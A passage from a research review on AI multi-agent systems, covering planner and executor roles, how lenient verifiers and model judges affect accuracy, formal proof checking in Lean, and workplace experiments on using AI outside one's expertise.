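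With the GPT models, a weaker executor did no harm, but a weaker planner lowered results by more than 21 points. With the Gemini models, a weaker planner lowered them by about 31 points and a weaker executor by about 24. The results support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that a strong executor can't make up for a weak planner. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash executor completed 69.0% of the tasks when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro planned, about twice as many as when Gemini 2.0 Flash planned.

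Above a certain level, though, the planner's strength hardly mattered. GPT-5-nano scored 72.3% with GPT-5 as its planner and 71.8% with GPT-5-mini. All the Claude combinations scored between 77% and 85%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with its own plans than with those of the larger Claude Opus 4.1. The DeepSeek combinations were all within four points of one another. For tasks like these, a stronger planner seems to add little once the planner is good enough.

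The planner also needs a record of the earlier steps. In a longer version of the test, with GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini executing, the system completed 69.5% of tasks when neither model had this record and 86.6% when only the planner had it. Giving the executor a record of its own earlier steps as well brought no further improvement, though it did help with some of the Gemini models. Dong and colleagues did not test a system in which only the executor had a record, so it is hard to compare how much each role needs one.

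Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, tried to measure how much each role gains from a larger model. Their system carries out tasks on websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. A planner sets the next goal, an actor decides where to click or what to type, and a memory manager retrieves useful records of earlier tasks. They enlarged one component at a time and fitted a line to the results:

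y = α log(x) + β

Here y is the percentage of tasks completed, x is the model's size in billions of parameters, β is a constant, and α is the slope, which shows how much a larger model helps. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the line accounts for.

| Component enlarged | α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 |

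If the logarithm is to base 10, as the size of the scores suggests, making the planner ten times larger adds 16 points, and doing the same for the actor adds 12. But the lines are fitted to only four models, and the position of the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the x-axis is a guess because Google hasn't published its size. The table also implies that enlarging the planner alone helps slightly more than enlarging everything, which is hard to believe. An error large enough to cause that could also explain some of the gap between the planner's gain and the actor's. The order of the three components is plausible, but the slopes are too uncertain for precise estimates.

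In a firmer and more surprising result from Wu and colleagues, a single GPT-4o completed 20.4% of the tasks in one test, while two copies, one planning and one acting, completed 44.2%. Knowledge can't explain the difference, because both setups used the same model. A planner that doesn't also have to choose where to click may lose track of the goal less often.

Park and Kwon (2026), however, argue in *Multi²* that splitting a long task into smaller goals has reduced planning failures, and that systems now fail mainly because small errors in execution accumulate. They worked with simulated worlds that a model explores through text, where finding a plant, for example, can take many separate actions. In their examples of failure, other systems keep issuing commands that the world rejects, or repeat the same action without making progress.

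Park and Kwon's system trains a planner to imitate examples of good goals and lets the executor improve through practice. With an 8B model in both roles, it scored 67.6% on simulated science tasks, compared with 60.5% for Glider, an earlier system that mainly keeps improving its planner. Its lead was larger on unfamiliar household tasks, 56.4% to 37.9%, but Glider was ahead by almost four points on unfamiliar science tasks. Park and Kwon also tried the reverse, with the planner learning through practice and the executor by imitation, and it did worst of the four arrangements they compared.

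That seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who let only the planner practise and raised one system's success rate from 27.4% to 35.1%. Both results can be right, because improving the role that is currently failing helps most. In PEAR, the executor calls a few well-described functions, so little difficulty remains once there is a sensible plan. In Park and Kwon's worlds, the executor still faces most of the difficulty after receiving a sensible goal, such as finding a plant. Neither Park and Kwon nor Wu and colleagues show that one role is harder in general.

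Drexler's services are, in theory, closer to the PEAR case. If each service is good at its own job, as he assumed, the remaining failures should mostly be in dividing the work and connecting the results. However, an executor in PEAR can recognize an odd instruction in plain language, while a narrow service may process a badly chosen request without difficulty and return a useless answer.

### Format, reasoning or breadth

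A weak planner may fail because it doesn't know enough about the subject, reasons badly, or can't write a plan in the form the program requires. Only failure from a lack of knowledge would support step 4, but these experiments compare models that differ in all three ways.

The format of a plan can matter more than one would expect. Orogat and colleagues compared three ways of having a model answer ordinary test questions: directly, after writing a plan in its own words, and after writing a plan in the fixed format required by CrewAI, a popular toolkit for groups of agents. The same model wrote the plan and answered the question.

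| Model and test | No plan (%) | Plan in own words (%) | Plan in fixed format (%) | Plans that broke the format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, school arithmetic | 13.0 | 28.7 | 3.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition mathematics | 80.0 | 76.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 86.0 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, competition mathematics | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |

Qwen-7B more than doubled its score when it could plan in its own words, but lost most of its score when it had to use the fixed format. The fixed-format result alone would suggest that the model can't plan. Orogat and colleagues therefore blame formatting rather than bad reasoning for most of the damage to weaker models. Formatting doesn't explain GPT-4.1's results, because it never broke the format but still lost 26 points in competition mathematics and 13.5 in school arithmetic. It lost even more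 in arithmetic when it planned in its own words, so some plans seem to do harm whatever their form.

The newest models tested, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, never broke the format either, and their accuracy changed by less than four points on every test. Planning only made them slower, with Claude Opus 5 taking up to 15 times as long. The questions were short and left nothing to delegate, so the result is little evidence of whether such models can divide a large task. It does suggest that formatting failures are a problem for weaker models and that current ones have largely overcome it.

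PEAR also requires its planners to write in a fixed format, which may explain part of the poor results of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-nano. The rest is more likely due to weak reasoning than narrow knowledge, since updating a rent payment and shopping on Amazon require no specialized knowledge. These experiments show that a planner has to keep track of a goal, order the steps and notice what is missing. They hardly test whether a planner must know chemistry to plan work for a chemistry service.

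The Conductor offers a little evidence that skill at dividing tasks can transfer between fields. When the example plans in its prompt came from the same kinds of problems as its training, including programming, it scored 58.3 on LiveCodeBench. With examples from medicine, advanced mathematics and number puzzles, it scored 64.3. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the familiar examples made the Conductor more likely to copy them. Either way, it could learn something about organizing programming work from plans for medical questions. But it started from a model already trained on text about all these subjects, including programming.

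On the simulated science tasks, Park and Kwon's more specialized 8B system scored 67.6% on familiar kinds of task but only 30.7% on unfamiliar ones. In a separate comparison of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, size made little difference on familiar tasks, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the idea that broad knowledge helps mainly when a system lacks relevant experience. The unfamiliar tasks may also just be harder, because a system with no special training did less than half as well on them as on the familiar ones. And since the planner and executor used the same model, the extra size may have helped the executor more than the planner.

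A better test of step 4 would keep the planner's reasoning ability the same and vary only its information about the workers' fields. The test could give the same model the postcard about fatigue for half of a set of bridges and check whether it asks for the truck counts. The workers would also have to be too narrow to fill the gap themselves. Nielsen and colleagues name workers other than language models, such as systems that predict protein shapes or control robots, as an extension they haven't yet explored. A protein predictor needs a sequence of amino acids. If the coordinator sends it a question about a disease instead, the predictor can't turn that question into the right sequence, however well it predicts shapes.

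## Judging the work that comes back

A protein structure predictor given the wrong sequence will still return a structure, which may look as convincing as any other. The orchestrator then has to recognize that the result is useless, and how much it must know to do so depends largely on whether checking the work is easier than doing it.

Checking work is sometimes far easier than doing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who can count to nine can check the solution in a minute. But checking a translation from Hungarian requires someone who reads Hungarian, and that person could probably have translated the text. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics students who use AI, similarly distinguishes bounded checks from work such as modelling an ill-defined problem, where verification "collapses back into full competence". People who understand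 the least are also the worst at judging their own understanding, so they may not realize that they need to check.

Economists also classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a coat, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a tin of soup. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't readily judge even after use. Repairs are the usual example. If a mechanic replaces a car's alternator and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old alternator was faulty.

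In the bridge example, the city can eventually check the cost estimate against the builders' bills and the traffic forecast against ten years of traffic. The structural simulation is much closer to a credence good. If it predicts that the bridge is too weak, the city reinforces the bridge, and nobody learns whether it would have stood anyway. A bridge that the simulation rates as strong enough may stand for decades only because the heaviest loads never occur together. A long list of satisfied clients is therefore weak evidence that a simulation service is good, which limits what an orchestrator can learn from records.

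### What a lenient verifier costs

Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of right work but also 40% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 results, 700 are right and the verifier accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 120 of the 300 wrong ones. So 665 of the 785 accepted results are right, or 85%. In general, the share is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance that the worker is right, t is the share of right work that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong work that it accepts. If a job has ten steps and all of them must be right, the chance of success is the share of accepted work that is right, raised to the tenth power.

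| Verifier | Right work accepted (%) | Wrong work accepted (%) | Accepted results that are right (%) | Ten steps all right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 70 | 3 |
| Lenient | 95 | 40 | 85 | 19 |
| Lenient, but never rejects right work | 100 | 40 | 85 | 21 |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 98 | 80 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from rejecting wrong work. Doing so adds little work, because the worker needs about 1.5 attempts per step with the strict verifier and 1.3 with the lenient one.

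These figures assume that the worker redoes rejected work until the verifier accepts it, that every new attempt has the same 70% chance of being right, and that the steps are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula as the limit of accuracy as the number of attempts grows, and shows that the second assumption can fail badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, averaged a 27% success rate on 128 competition mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

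In the extreme case, the worker always gets seven tasks in ten right and always fails the other three. Retrying one of those three can't produce a right answer, but it gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong one. If the worker keeps trying, even the strict verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer, and accepted results will be right only 70% of the time, as if there were no verifier. Limiting attempts helps. If the orchestrator gives up after three rejections and reports the task as unsolved, the strict verifier lets through about 14% of the impossible tasks and the lenient one about 78%.

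A verifier can also do harm when nobody redoes the work it rejects. One of Iyengar's datasets contains an AI agent's attempts to fix software faults. When the agent had only one attempt at each fault, rejecting the fixes that a model judge rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them.

The lenient verifier in the table is realistic. On another set of mathematics problems, eight model judges accepted, on average, 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones.

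Replacing a worker with a better one can make the verifier catch a smaller share of errors. Iyengar used a fixed set of tests to check programs by 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models acting as judges also have more trouble detecting errors by stronger models. A better worker is usually still worth having. If a worker is right 95% of the time and the verifier accepts 60% of its errors, 97% of accepted results are right, though the remaining errors will be the ones that look most like good work.

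### Grading answers one couldn't give

If judging needed little knowledge of the subject, a model should be able to grade answers to questions that it can't answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. They combined 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark with 160 finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the finance questions and full answers to them, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, with the same professionals marking the finance ones. Five of the models then acted as judges.

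In one version of the test, the judge saw one right answer and one wrong answer and had to choose the right one. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A reference is a model answer that the judge can compare with the ones it is grading.

| Judge | Could answer the question, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, its own answer as reference | Couldn't answer, expert's answer as reference |
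|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions that it couldn't answer itself. The judges did well on the same questions once they had a correct answer (last column), so it is unlikely that these questions are simply harder to grade. The judges could evidently compare answers easily but lacked the knowledge to grade them unaided.

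The reference has to be right. Across all five judges, agreement was 0.69 when they were given an expert's reference, 0.46 when they had none and 0.21 when they were given one deliberately altered to be wrong. Models can't be relied on to write the references. The older benchmark came with 40 answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of them wrong or badly reasoned.

People can also grade outside their own field if they have the answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors without specialized legal expertise marked a model's answers to legal questions, using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed with each other at 0.88 on the same scale, though no lawyer checked whether their marks were right. An orchestrator rarely has this advantage, because if it had the correct load calculation for the bridge, it wouldn't need the simulation. Reference answers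 are more useful for testing a service in advance on problems that somebody has already solved.

A newer experiment complicates the link between solving and judging. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by AI models, and experts with PhD-level training in mathematics decided which were valid. Other models then judged the same proofs. The last column applies the formula above to each judge, again assuming a worker that is right 70% of the time.

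| Judge | Own score on undergraduate proofs (%) | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Ten steps all right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 26.7 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 29.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 12 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 95.2 | 61.3 | 9 |

Across all eleven configurations tested, Kong and colleagues found that stronger provers were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, though some also rejected valid ones over small faults. But Claude Opus 4.8 proved more than twice as much as Intern-S2-Preview-35B and was no better at rejecting invalid proofs. Ability in the subject helps, but a capable model can still be a lenient judge. The models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which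 an earlier AI judge had been inconsistent.

A model can also reject flawed work without understanding what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it also gave a satisfactory account of the error in only 55.1%. An orchestrator that sends work back for the wrong reason may get the same error again, along with a change to a part that was fine.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which was the weakest prover in the table but was freely available to modify. They trained it on about 2,000 proofs that experts had marked and about 1,200 repaired ones, and had it accept a proof only if it found no fault in eight separate readings. It did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on proofs it hadn't seen. A poor solver can therefore become a good judge, but only after experts have marked many examples in the field.

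How well a model judges also depends on whose work it is judging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models judge answers on nine kinds of task and calculated how much each judge would raise accuracy if the worker kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The lenient verifier in the first example above would raise accuracy by 15 points. The calculated gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those of unrelated models. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and closely related models. In *TMAS* (2026), a judge built on the same model as the worker gave an average score of 0.854 on problems the worker never solved, and only 0.744 on problems the worker sometimes solved.

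Lu, Teehan and colleagues also found consistently larger gains on some of the mathematical and logical tasks, including those where a judge can work through the steps. A judge has to know or look up facts such as the date of a treaty or the fatigue limit of a particular steel, because it can't work them out that way. Judging may therefore need the most prior knowledge in fields that depend on facts.

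### A proof that nobody had to follow

The best case for checking work without expertise comes from mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is a small program that tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which requires no understanding of the proof's subject.

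On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files passed and that one independently written checker verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

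No human judge could match this. If every line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error the checker missed, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about one in 24 million. The community's confidence depends on a checker that accepts no wrong steps if it works as intended. In the formula, f is then zero, so it hardly matters how often the worker is wrong.

Anyone who relies on a proof checker still has to trust it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. One response was to run many checkers written by different people, hoping they wouldn't share a bug. Breitner had also just created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Providing that assurance took great expertise in logic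 and programming, but the finished checker works for any branch of mathematics.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Someone might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

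This mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement and somebody would eventually ask why. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If a slip had limited n to multiples of 4, Lean would have accepted a proof that mathematicians have known for centuries, and its report would have looked the same. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed it did.

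For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which was in Lean's standard library before the proof existed. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. Lean code for the classification of finite simple groups, another famous theorem, leaves people more to check because it needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the result. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

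The mathematician who confirms the statement doesn't have to be able to prove it, and for more than 160 years nobody could. So a judge doesn't always have to be as competent as the worker. But the mathematician does need some knowledge of the field. A coordinator that certified theorems from every branch of mathematics would need some knowledge of each branch, or would need experts to have vetted the statements in advance, much as a bridge engineer could define the measurements for trusses.

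The bridge has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check that the simulation solved its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe a ninety-year-old truss with a corroded member behind a sign. The claim "the bridge is safe" has no agreed formal version until someone decides how heavy the trucks will be, how quickly the steel will rust and how small a chance of collapse is acceptable, and most of the engineering goes into those decisions.

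Engineers can partly check the simulation by parking loaded trucks on the bridge and measuring how far it bends, and anyone can compare the result with the prediction. This tests whether the simulation has the bridge's present stiffness right, but reveals little about fatigue or the foundations. Someone also has to think of the test. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) makes the same point about programming: without reliable tests, a model has to produce both the programs and the evidence for choosing among them, and making the model smaller may remove its ability to produce that evidence.

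### Buying judgment

The orchestrator could pay another service to judge the simulation. In the worked example, suppose two lenient verifiers examine every result and both must accept it. If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong result only 16% of the time. Accepted results are then right 93% of the time, and ten steps succeed 48% of the time. If the second verifier makes the same mistakes as the first, ten steps still succeed only 19% of the time, and the money spent on the second verifier is wasted.

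Real judges are somewhere in between. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong mathematics answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, roughly 15% would have. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict slightly increased the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, however, it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which three models together agreed with expert markers better than the best of the three alone, provided they had the full grading material.

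Voting among the workers has the same problem. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had 30 agents built on two closely related Claude models attempt 55 software repairs. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the repairs, so a vote would have failed there too, and all 30 failed on some. Although the agents had different instructions and made different random choices, they apparently found the same repairs hard.

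Adversarial review uses a reviewer whose job is to find faults. This can reduce what an orchestrator needs to know, because confirming a specific fault is often easier than finding it. Few people would think to check the simulation's truck numbers, but anyone can compare them with the forecast once a reviewer objects that the simulation assumes 400 heavy trucks a day and the forecast predicts 800. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system for checking mathematical solutions in which one component proposes errors and another decides whether each is real. Giving the first component solutions broken into finer pieces initially caught more bad solutions, but the improvement then levelled off.

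Some objections are harder to settle. If a reviewer objects that the simulation treats the truss's joints as pins when they are partly rigid, an orchestrator has to know whether that matters for this bridge. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an economist's use of an AI reviewer to attack proofs in economic theory. The reviewer raised false alarms, such as demands for unnecessary generality, that a human had to sort out. The more serious risk was that the reviewer would miss an error. Failing to break a claim doesn't show that it's true, and a mistaken step that both the author and the reviewer believe will survive any number of attacks.

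An orchestrator without engineering knowledge could respond to every unresolved objection by ordering a physical test or assuming the worst. That would be safe, but a city that always assumed the worst would reinforce bridges that don't need it. An orchestrator that knows some engineering can dismiss the trivial objections and spend the money on the others, which is part of what a nuclear licensee is expected to do under the intelligent-customer rule.

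When an orchestrator buys judgment, much of the knowledge it needs is therefore about how to choose reviewers. Some of that choice requires no engineering knowledge. The orchestrator can learn which services share an underlying model and avoid hiring them to check each other, a precaution that Lu, Teehan and colleagues' results support. It can also avoid a reviewer that earns more when the city builds more. Both precautions rely on knowledge of who knows what.

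Judging a reviewer is harder, because a review of a credence good is itself close to a credence good. The city could have an engineer insert errors into reports from old projects, then count how many each reviewer catches. The orchestrator could then choose reviewers by score, and the city could reuse the test for many bridges. But the scores would cover only the kinds of error the engineer thought of. If none of the test reports omits the foundations, the city won't learn which reviewers would notice that the report on this bridge omits them.

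## Using knowledge one has no background in

Even if every result the orchestrator accepts is correct, it still has to use them. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that a recipient without related knowledge will use them poorly, but they had only research budgets to test it with. With AI, researchers can test the theory more directly by giving the same information to recipients with different backgrounds and measuring how well each uses it.

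### Language models with the answer in front of them

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) asked small language models 1,000 questions from two standard collections, one of single facts and one that requires combining facts. Pandey first asked each model every question without a passage, to separate the questions it could already answer from those it couldn't. Pandey then searched 500,000 short Wikipedia passages, found ones containing the answers to 756 of the questions, and asked those questions again with the matching passage in the prompt.

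| Model size (parameters) | Right with the passage, among questions it couldn't answer before (%) | Right with the passage, among questions it could answer before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 12.8 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 14.6 | 58.4 |

The smallest model could answer only 11 questions unaided, so its last figure means little. The other models did much better where they already knew something, which seems to fit the theory. But the difference between the columns is weak evidence that background helps a model read, because a model that knows the answer can give it without using the passage.

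Missing background can't explain the low figures in the last column, because the 7B model had just answered all of those questions correctly. Adding a passage that contained the right answer made it fail on 41.6% of them. In a smaller trial with ordinary search results, Pandey told the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped, and it still did worse than with no passages. The problem looks like poor reading skill or a tendency to get distracted.

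The passages are a bigger problem. Pandey's collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet three quarters of the questions had a matching passage, because any passage containing the answer counted as a match. Such a small sample would rarely include the article that answers the question, so many passages probably mentioned the answer in another context. One question asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, and the 3B model replied that it couldn't tell from the passage. If the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber but not the musical, the model was right, but Pandey counted its reply as a failure. Pandey removed the worst-matching 15% of passages and found almost no change, but this check shows little if most of the matches were poor. The scoring was also strict about wording, and accepting longer answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

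Passages like these test something close to absorptive capacity. A paragraph about Danish football that mentions Denmark can help a reader answer "What country is the Jutland Peninsula in?", but only if the reader already knows some geography. An orchestrator is often in a similar position, because a service's result may matter for a question that the service never mentions.

When the supplied text is clearly relevant, even a small model can make good use of it. Krumdick and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which Pandey also used, as a judge. On questions it couldn't answer itself, its agreement with human experts tripled once it had an expert's answer to compare with. Pandey's figures don't necessarily rule out the orchestrators that Su and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues trained, which are about the same size. Those orchestrators were trained for their job, and Pandey expects that training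 models to work with supplied text would help a good deal. Pandey tested no model above eight billion parameters, and guesses that reliable use of passages may need a larger one.

Removing a model's knowledge of a subject while leaving its reading skill intact separates the two more cleanly. Research on models trained without certain subject matter has generally found that they can still make considerable use of information about it in the prompt. For a model that reads well, supplied text can therefore replace at least part of the missing background. That weakens step 4, because an orchestrator might only need to be able to read about most fields, not know them already. Someone or something still has to choose the text, however. A page on metal fatigue would help the orchestrator with the bridge, but the need for it would first have to be recognized.

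### What a report leaves out

An orchestrator may also fail because the information it needs never reached it. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate this from poor use of information by writing a planner's chance of failure as:

V + e

V is the lowest chance of failure any planner could achieve with the information available, and e is the extra chance of failure from using that information badly. Thinking harder about the same reports can reduce e, but only new information can reduce V.

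One experiment tested the difference on eight scheduling problems. Each had four to eight appointments and too little regular capacity for all of them, but an outside provider could take some. A specialist read the record for each appointment and reported only whether one particular provider was available. A language model planned the schedule from these reports, and two reviewers then checked its plan. The planner and the reviewer that saw only the same reports each got five of the eight problems right. The reviewer that could open the records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 records on average.

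Ao and colleagues then calculated the best possible decision from the reports. The planner and the first reviewer had made that decision every time, so e was zero. V averaged 0.454, so even a perfect planner would expect to solve only about 4.4 of the eight problems. Eight problems are too few to show how often this happens in practice, but on these eight a more knowledgeable coordinator would have done no better without access to the records.

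Reports of the same length can also differ greatly in usefulness, depending on which facts they contain. Suppose two technicians each have one free slot out of 100, numbered 00 to 99, and a job needs both of them at the same time. Each reports one digit of their slot to a coordinator. If both report the first digit and both digits are 4, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the technicians can meet. If one reports a first digit of 4 and the other a second digit of 7, only slot 47 can work, and two checks are enough. Whoever designs the reports has to know how the two facts will fit together, which Henderson and Clark called architectural knowledge.

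Reports that often let the coordinator finish immediately can require many further reads in the remaining cases. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, one more than regular capacity can handle, and each has a 10% chance of having an outside provider, who could be any of 100 people. If each specialist reports whether one named person is available, the coordinator can occasionally finish at once, but it needs about nine further reads on average. If each specialist instead reports whether anyone is available, the coordinator never needs more than one. Similarly, a service that always tries to return a finished answer may leave out information the orchestrator needs when that answer doesn't settle the question.

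An orchestrator with access to sources can still need background. In these problems, the records were short descriptions that any language model could read. The source behind the simulation's figure of 1.3 is a detailed model of the truss. An orchestrator with no engineering knowledge could open that model but wouldn't learn much from it. An orchestrator with engineering knowledge but only the figure would have the same problem as Boeing's engineers.

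### Web analysts, marketers and software developers

The closest test with people is an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (*The GenAI Wall Effect*, 2025) asked 78 employees to plan and then write an article for the company's website, and gave some of them an AI tool IG had built for such work. The web analysts wrote such articles as part of their jobs. The marketing specialists did related work but had not written any. The technology specialists were mostly software developers and data scientists, whose work was unrelated to marketing.

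IG graded the results from 1 to 5. Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026) and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) give the average grades.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| 26 marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| 40 technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

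With AI, all three groups planned about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote about as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists didn't. Harvard Business Review gives the technology specialists' average for writing with AI as 3.38, not 3.42, and reports that it was essentially the same as their average without AI. According to Rand, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without.

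Interviews suggested why the technology specialists gained so little. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that the specialists often made the AI's draft worse. They wrote as if for technical documentation, making the article too short for search engines and removing phrases that invited the reader to act. One data scientist, who had added random material to make the text sound more like marketing, admitted, "I didn't fully understand what it was doing". Others pasted in the AI's suggestions unchanged. Bojinov told the workplace publication Charter that people in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model".

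It would help to know what grade the AI's unedited draft would have received. If it was above 3.42, the technology specialists should have left the draft alone. An orchestrator faces the same choice when it adapts one service's result for another. If it shortens an inspection report to fit a simulation's input, for example, it could remove the measurement that matters most.

The pattern fits Lane and Lubatkin's view that absorptive capacity depends on how much the recipient has in common with the source. But the experiment was small, with only about six web analysts on each side of the comparison if half of each group had the AI. It also covered one kind of article at one company, with AI from 2024. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift as AI improves.

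### An adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured profits and sales instead of grades. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as cafes, farms and car washes. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their account of the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, half of the owners could use WhatsApp to ask a version of GPT-4 for business advice from May to November 2023. The others received an online training guide. Four fifths of the owners had never used generative AI before.

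On average, the adviser made almost no difference. But with the adviser, revenues and profits were about 15% higher for businesses that had been in the top half before the trial and nearly 10% lower for those in the bottom half. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, presents the benefit more cautiously than the harm.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, some of it generic and some more specific. The weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements, which often cost them more than they brought in. The stronger owners found changes that suited their businesses. One who ran a cybercafe started renting out gaming accessories, and another sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

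The researchers interpret this as a difference in judgment. They may be right, but they randomly assigned access to the adviser, not the advice itself. Struggling owners may also have had less money to try anything ambitious. The 2024 version of the paper instead suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The evidence that the adviser helped some owners and hurt others is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation.

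If the explanation based on judgment is right, the owners' problem wasn't a lack of broad knowledge. GPT-4 could supply general knowledge about pricing and advertising, but it couldn't see the shop or its customers. The owners had to supply their own knowledge of both and connect it with the advice. This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's point that technical competence must be combined with familiarity with the firm's own needs.

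### Product ideas at Procter and Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gives the most encouraging result for people working outside their field. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how 791 employees spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing which came from pairs or from people who had used the tool.

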